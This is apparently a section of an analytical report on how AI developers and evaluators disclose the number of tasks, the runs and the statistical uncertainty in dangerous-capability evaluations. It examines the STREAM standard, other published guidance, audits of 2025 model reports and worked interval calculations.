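A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point if it gives only the stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise a report only if it satisfies every criterion. The separate grades are more informative than the total because all the criteria have equal weight. A report that leaves out the number of tasks loses as many points as one that leaves out how long staff had to consider the results before release.

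The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. The information has to appear in the model report itself. If a developer uses a published benchmark and the number of questions appears only in the original paper, the report doesn't meet the criterion.

### STREAM on tasks, runs and uncertainty

Under criterion 2.i, a report must at least "clearly state the number of unique questions or other items" in the runs it describes. If the evaluators used the whole test, that number alone earns full marks. If they used part of it, they must also give the size of the original test and explain how they chose the part.

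Because the items have to be unique, an evaluator who makes five attempts at each of 20 tasks must report 20 items, not 100. The rule on partial tests would have helped with OpenAI's FrontierMath scores, where the benchmark has 43 problems but most of the percentages fit 41. (STREAM itself applies only to chemistry and biology, though its authors think other fields could easily adapt it.)

When a test gives a model a long task to complete with tools, evaluators should report the number of subtasks or some other indication of the task's size. Readers could easily mistake the number of subtasks for a sample size. AISI's simulated company network has 32 steps but is only one network, so a report on it should state both the number of steps and the number of networks.

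Criterion 4.ii, on uncertainty and runs, requires at least "an appropriate measure of statistical uncertainty", such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level stated. For full marks, the report must also give the number of runs and label the uncertainty clearly. In the invented example, "9 of 20 tasks (45%; 95% Wilson interval 26% to 66%), one attempt per task" would satisfy both criteria, while "0.450" would satisfy neither.

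McCaslin and colleagues let evaluators choose the uncertainty measure, and their own sample answers show why this can be a problem. In one, an imaginary model called Apex scores 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another gives the standard deviation of this score as 8.2 percentage points. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of 10 gives a standard error of 2.6, and two standard errors either side of 47.3% gives the same interval. So the interval appears to cover only the variation between runs on the same questions, not the variation from the choice of questions.

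If model A passed the same nine of its 20 tasks in all ten runs, an interval calculated this way would run from 45% to 45%. The developer could report that interval and the number of runs and get full marks under STREAM, although A's pass rate on similar tasks would be much less certain. NIST's *New Report*, announcing its statistical study of 22 language models, lists mixing up different notions of performance as a common weakness of benchmark analysis. The developer could prevent that confusion here by adding a few words, such as "interval for these 20 tasks only", but STREAM doesn't require them.

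It also has no rule on decimal places. The sample answers mostly use one, even where the interval is ten points wide.

### A difference without an interval

STREAM's sample answers include a table of results for Apex under different conditions. One condition adds scaffolding, which is software that helps a model plan or use tools. Another also gives the model more time and text to work with, and uses the best of five answers. The table gives a 95% interval for each score but not for the differences between scores. The last column below adds intervals for the differences, assuming the errors in the scores are independent.

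| Invented results from STREAM | Mean score (95% interval) | Printed difference | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard conditions | 47.3% (42.1 to 52.5) | | |
| Added scaffolding | 52.6% (47.9 to 57.3) | +5.3 points | −1.7 to 12.3 |
| Added scaffolding, higher limits, best of five | 63.7% (58.9 to 68.5) | +16.4 points | 9.3 to 23.5 |

The 16.4-point gain is clear, though part of it may come from picking the best of five answers. The 5.3-point gain could be due to chance. The arithmetic suggests that the intervals cover only variation between runs, in which case it is right to treat the two results as independent. If the intervals also covered the choice of questions, a paired comparison would be better, because the model answered the same questions under both conditions. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two results, the interval for the 5.3-point gain would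 run from 0.3 to 10.3, which excludes zero. Readers therefore need to know what the printed intervals cover to tell whether scaffolding helped.

The number of runs is also unclear, because the table describes the 47.3% as the mean of five runs, while the sample answer for criterion 4.ii gives the same score and interval for ten. With the same spread between runs, five runs would give an interval about 1.4 times as wide as ten.

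McCaslin and colleagues argue that uncertainty measures help readers judge whether a difference between two scores is more than noise, and they require these measures for human scores too. But none of their criteria requires an interval for the difference itself, so readers may check whether the two scores' intervals overlap instead. Another sample answer gives human experts a mean score of 62%, with a 95% interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. Apex's interval ends at 52.5%, so the two overlap slightly. Yet if the experts took the same test as Apex, their lead is 14.7 points, with an interval of roughly 3 to 26, so they did better than the model.

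To earn full marks under STREAM, developers must give the number of human graders and, where refusals affected the results, explain by how much. The criteria don't mention crashed attempts or groups of related tasks, either of which can change what a score on 20 tasks means.

### What other guidance covers

Other organisations have published advice for evaluators, most of it broader than STREAM and less specific about numbers. In the table, "silent" means the document has no explicit requirement.

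| Document | Number of tasks | Number of runs | Uncertainty | Decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Required | Required for full marks | Required | Silent |
| Canadian government post | Silent, but evaluators should describe the dataset in detail | Silent | Confidence intervals for nearly all evaluations | Silent |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | Silent | Silent | Silent, but reports should note concerns about statistical power | Silent |
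| SecureBio's practices under AEF-1 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The Canadian post, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, comes from ISED, the government department that houses the country's AI safety institute. It takes the firmest position on intervals, proposing that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. The post doesn't name its method, but the interval matches the Wilson method. The normal approximation would give 76% to 90%.

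The post then compares this model with one that scores 87 and suggests that, because the intervals overlap, there may be no reason to think the second is better. The conclusion is right, but overlap isn't a reliable way to reach it. If both models answered the same 100 questions, the best case for the second is that it answered correctly the same 83 as the first, plus four more. Even then, McNemar's mid-p test gives p = 0.0625, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

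A reader needs n to calculate an interval like this. ISED gives n in its example but doesn't tell evaluators to report it, perhaps because this seems too obvious to state.

The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, sorts information about biological safety tests into three tiers: what developers can publish, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. Benchmark accuracy and a study's limitations belong in the public tier, including any concerns about statistical power. A developer can hardly explain such a concern without saying how many questions there were. The brief also recommends that benchmark reports state whether the test is a single question or a series, but that recommendation doesn't cover the number of questions in the series.

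The AI Evaluator Forum, a membership group, has a standard for independent evaluators called AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it follows the standard. In it, SecureBio promises enough detail for readers to interpret the results properly and lists what it will disclose, including the tools the model had and how much access the developer gave. The list doesn't include sample size. An evaluator could argue that "enough detail" must include it, but nothing in the account explicitly requires it.

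Governments have also worked on shared guidance. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft set of voluntary practices. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and seven other countries, built on that draft in *Best Practice* (2026). *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators consider the number of items when choosing a benchmark, use a power analysis, and choose numbers of items and trials that balance statistical power against the budget.

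This is good advice for planning a test, but it covers few of the evaluations with the smallest samples. The guidance applies to existing automated tests, mainly of capability. It excludes tests in which a model acts as an agent with tools (such as a set of 20 simulated network attacks), tests of how a model tends to behave, attempts to break its safeguards, and trials with human participants.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets general principles. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The reproducibility requirement should lead developers to disclose the number of tasks and runs, at least to whoever has to reproduce the evaluation. Someone who repeats a test once and gets 55% instead of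 45% can't tell whether the results conflict without knowing how many tasks and runs produced each.

Machine-learning conferences have gone further in making disclosure routine. McCaslin and colleagues describe the Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist, introduced at NeurIPS in 2019, as perhaps the most successful example. Many conferences have adopted such checklists, which require authors to describe their models, data, code and experiments clearly. Reuel and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that forms and checklists take a lot of effort, make different teams repeat the same work, and have historically not caught on for documenting evaluations.

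Both may be right. A conference can make its checklist a condition of submission, but a developer that publishes its own system card doesn't need an editor's approval, so whether it follows a voluntary checklist depends on its goodwill or on pressure from readers.

### What three model reports disclosed in 2025

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the chemistry and biology benchmarks in three model reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose reports that were among the most detailed available. Two analysts graded most of the tests independently, but only one made the first assessment of the Gemini report. All three authors then discussed the grades, settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote, and invited each company's safety team to object before finalizing them.

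For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum on at least one test, and eight were fully satisfied. These totals take the best result for each criterion across all tests and companies, so they overstate how well any single test was documented. The best-documented test in the o3 report met at least the minimum for 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and the best in the Claude 4 report did so for 11 of 23. No test in the Gemini report did so for more than 5 of 19.

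Yet the Gemini report handled uncertainty best on one of the tests the three reports shared, a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. This test asks models to solve problems with laboratory procedures. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for its results, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two reports included, so its readers could not judge whether Gemini's scores were high.

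Practice in stating the number of tasks varied within a single report. Anthropic reported that its private bioweapons test had 33 questions. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers could improve their reports on published benchmarks by copying a few details from the original papers, such as the number of questions.

Readers can't always look up the number of questions behind a score. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both used an early version of the virology test with a slightly different set of questions from the final one. Someone who took n from the published paper might have used the wrong denominator, which is a good argument for STREAM's rule that the model report must state the number.

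The same test shows that reporting n and an interval isn't always enough. OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, using a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later tested the two models on its recommended version, which requires selecting every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Scores on the easier version may have been close to the highest it could measure, in which case even a very narrow interval around 59% would not have revealed the improvement.

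The audit covers only three reports, published within about ten weeks of each other and before STREAM existed, so the developers couldn't have been trying to follow it. The auditors helped write the standard and accept that reasonable people could grade some items differently. They had the impression that model reports were becoming more detailed over time.

A much larger audit suggests that thin reporting extends beyond safety tests. Reuel and colleagues checked the documentation of 635 public benchmarks against a list of 28 items. The median benchmark's documentation included 10.7% of the items. It always gave the scores but often left out the information needed to interpret them.

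They also compared 180 cases in which a developer and an outside evaluator both reported a model's score on the same benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers' records contained none. Some developers may have published these settings in places the database doesn't capture, so the true gap could be smaller.

Where several organisations had reported comparable results, about half of the groups of scores differed by more than 5%. Reuel and colleagues warn that this threshold ignores sampling variation. If a model had an independent 50% chance of passing each of 20 tasks, its scores on two runs would differ by more than five percentage points about 64% of the time. Without the sample size, readers can't tell which differences need an explanation.

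### Results from 2026

Recent results on small sets of tasks come in several forms. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra's score on 20 browser flaws as a percentage, without the number of attempts. Irregular gave only percentages for the difficulty levels within its test, while AISI gave counts, such as 6 of 10 attempts on its simulated network. AISI's form is the most useful and the shortest. These examples show the range of current practice, not how common each form is.

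Evaluators rarely have to calculate a margin of error by hand. The lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source testing program, prints a standard error beside most scores by default. The built-in scorers in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software, also generally report accuracy with a standard error. For model A in the invented example, the harness would print 0.4500 with a standard error of 0.1141.

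Copying this output into a report would be better than giving the score alone, but its four decimal places suggest far more precision than 20 tasks can support. If a model failed all 20 tasks, the standard error would be 0.0000, which falsely implies certainty, just as the normal interval would. Developers could safely copy the output if the program printed "9 of 20" and a Wilson interval instead.

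### Do the reasons for leaving numbers out apply to n?

Developers and researchers have given several reasons for keeping reports short. Some are good reasons to withhold other details, but they do little to justify withholding the number of tasks.

Good documentation takes work, and some of STREAM's criteria, such as those on human baselines, could be expensive to meet. More runs also cost money, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice. But STREAM only requires developers to state how many runs they did, even if they did just one. Developers already have the number of tasks, because they need it to calculate a percentage. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for all their STREAM criteria and found that many took only a few sentences.

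The sample size can still get lost as results pass between teams or file formats. Batzner and colleagues found that the sample-size field was usually empty in the shared database of evaluation results. When a developer hires an outside evaluator, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the evaluator fill in the parts it knows best. The evaluator could supply the counts with the scores, so the developer only has to copy them.

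AI companies often write model reports on tight commercial schedules, with several teams contributing. McCaslin and colleagues say this makes errors more likely, and they cite past releases in which staff had only hours or days to consider the results. A rushed team has good reason to skip a long account of its methods, but much less reason to omit the denominator, which lets readers check whether a score is possible and so catch some of the mistakes that rushing causes. STREAM's template has blanks for the number of items and the number of runs, so a team could draft both sentences before the test begins.

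The most serious objection to full disclosure is that a detailed report on a biological test could teach people how to misuse a model or point them to a weakness. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends leaving private test questions and specific model vulnerabilities out of public reports. ISED likewise advises evaluators to withhold dangerous datasets, but to publish how they built and checked them.

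The total number of questions seems unlikely to help an attacker. A developer that has already published "52%" reveals almost nothing dangerous by adding "17 of 33". McCaslin and colleagues consulted biosecurity experts and changed or removed criteria that reviewers considered sensitive, but they kept the criterion on the number of items, with no special warning.

Breaking a score down by topic is riskier, because showing that a model correctly answered all four questions about one dangerous technique could point an attacker towards that technique. Writing "100%" instead of "4 of 4" doesn't reduce this risk, so the developer should withhold the breakdown and still give the overall count. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, STREAM lets developers share it with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

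Evaluators also worry that developers will train models to pass a particular benchmark. SecureBio therefore reports only overall statistics, so that developers can't see which tasks to work on. This is a strong argument against publishing the full results grid for a private test, but without the grid, outsiders can't correct for related tasks or make their own paired comparisons.

An evaluator that keeps its task-level results private can still publish four counts for models A and B: the numbers of tasks that both passed, only A passed, only B passed and neither passed. These counts are enough for McNemar's test and a paired interval, and they don't identify any task. If some tasks are related, the evaluator can also calculate a clustered standard error from the private results and publish it.

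**Readability.** People who use evaluation results in government often have little time for technical detail, and all the policy specialists whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear conclusions. An interval for every score in a long table could make the conclusions harder to find, and some readers will misunderstand intervals. A developer could reasonably put most intervals in an appendix and keep the main text for the results that affect its decisions. "9 of 20 tasks" is as easy to read as "45%" and also gives readers a rough sense of how much evidence there is.

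ISED warns that rigid reporting rules could encourage evaluators to game them or discourage better methods. UK AISI's open questions include how flexible reporting templates should be and what evaluators should share. The concern about rigid rules is reasonable for intervals, since evaluators could satisfy a rule that only requires an interval by reporting a misleading one, such as 45% to 45%. A rule to state n is harder to game, provided it specifies that n counts unique tasks, and it doesn't tie evaluators to any statistical method.

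A company that wants to reassure the public may leave out the sample size because a small one makes the test look weak. For example, it may prefer "solved only 20% of our network attack challenges" to "solved 1 of 5". No source shows that a developer has left out a sample size for this reason, but readers can't rule it out when the number is missing.
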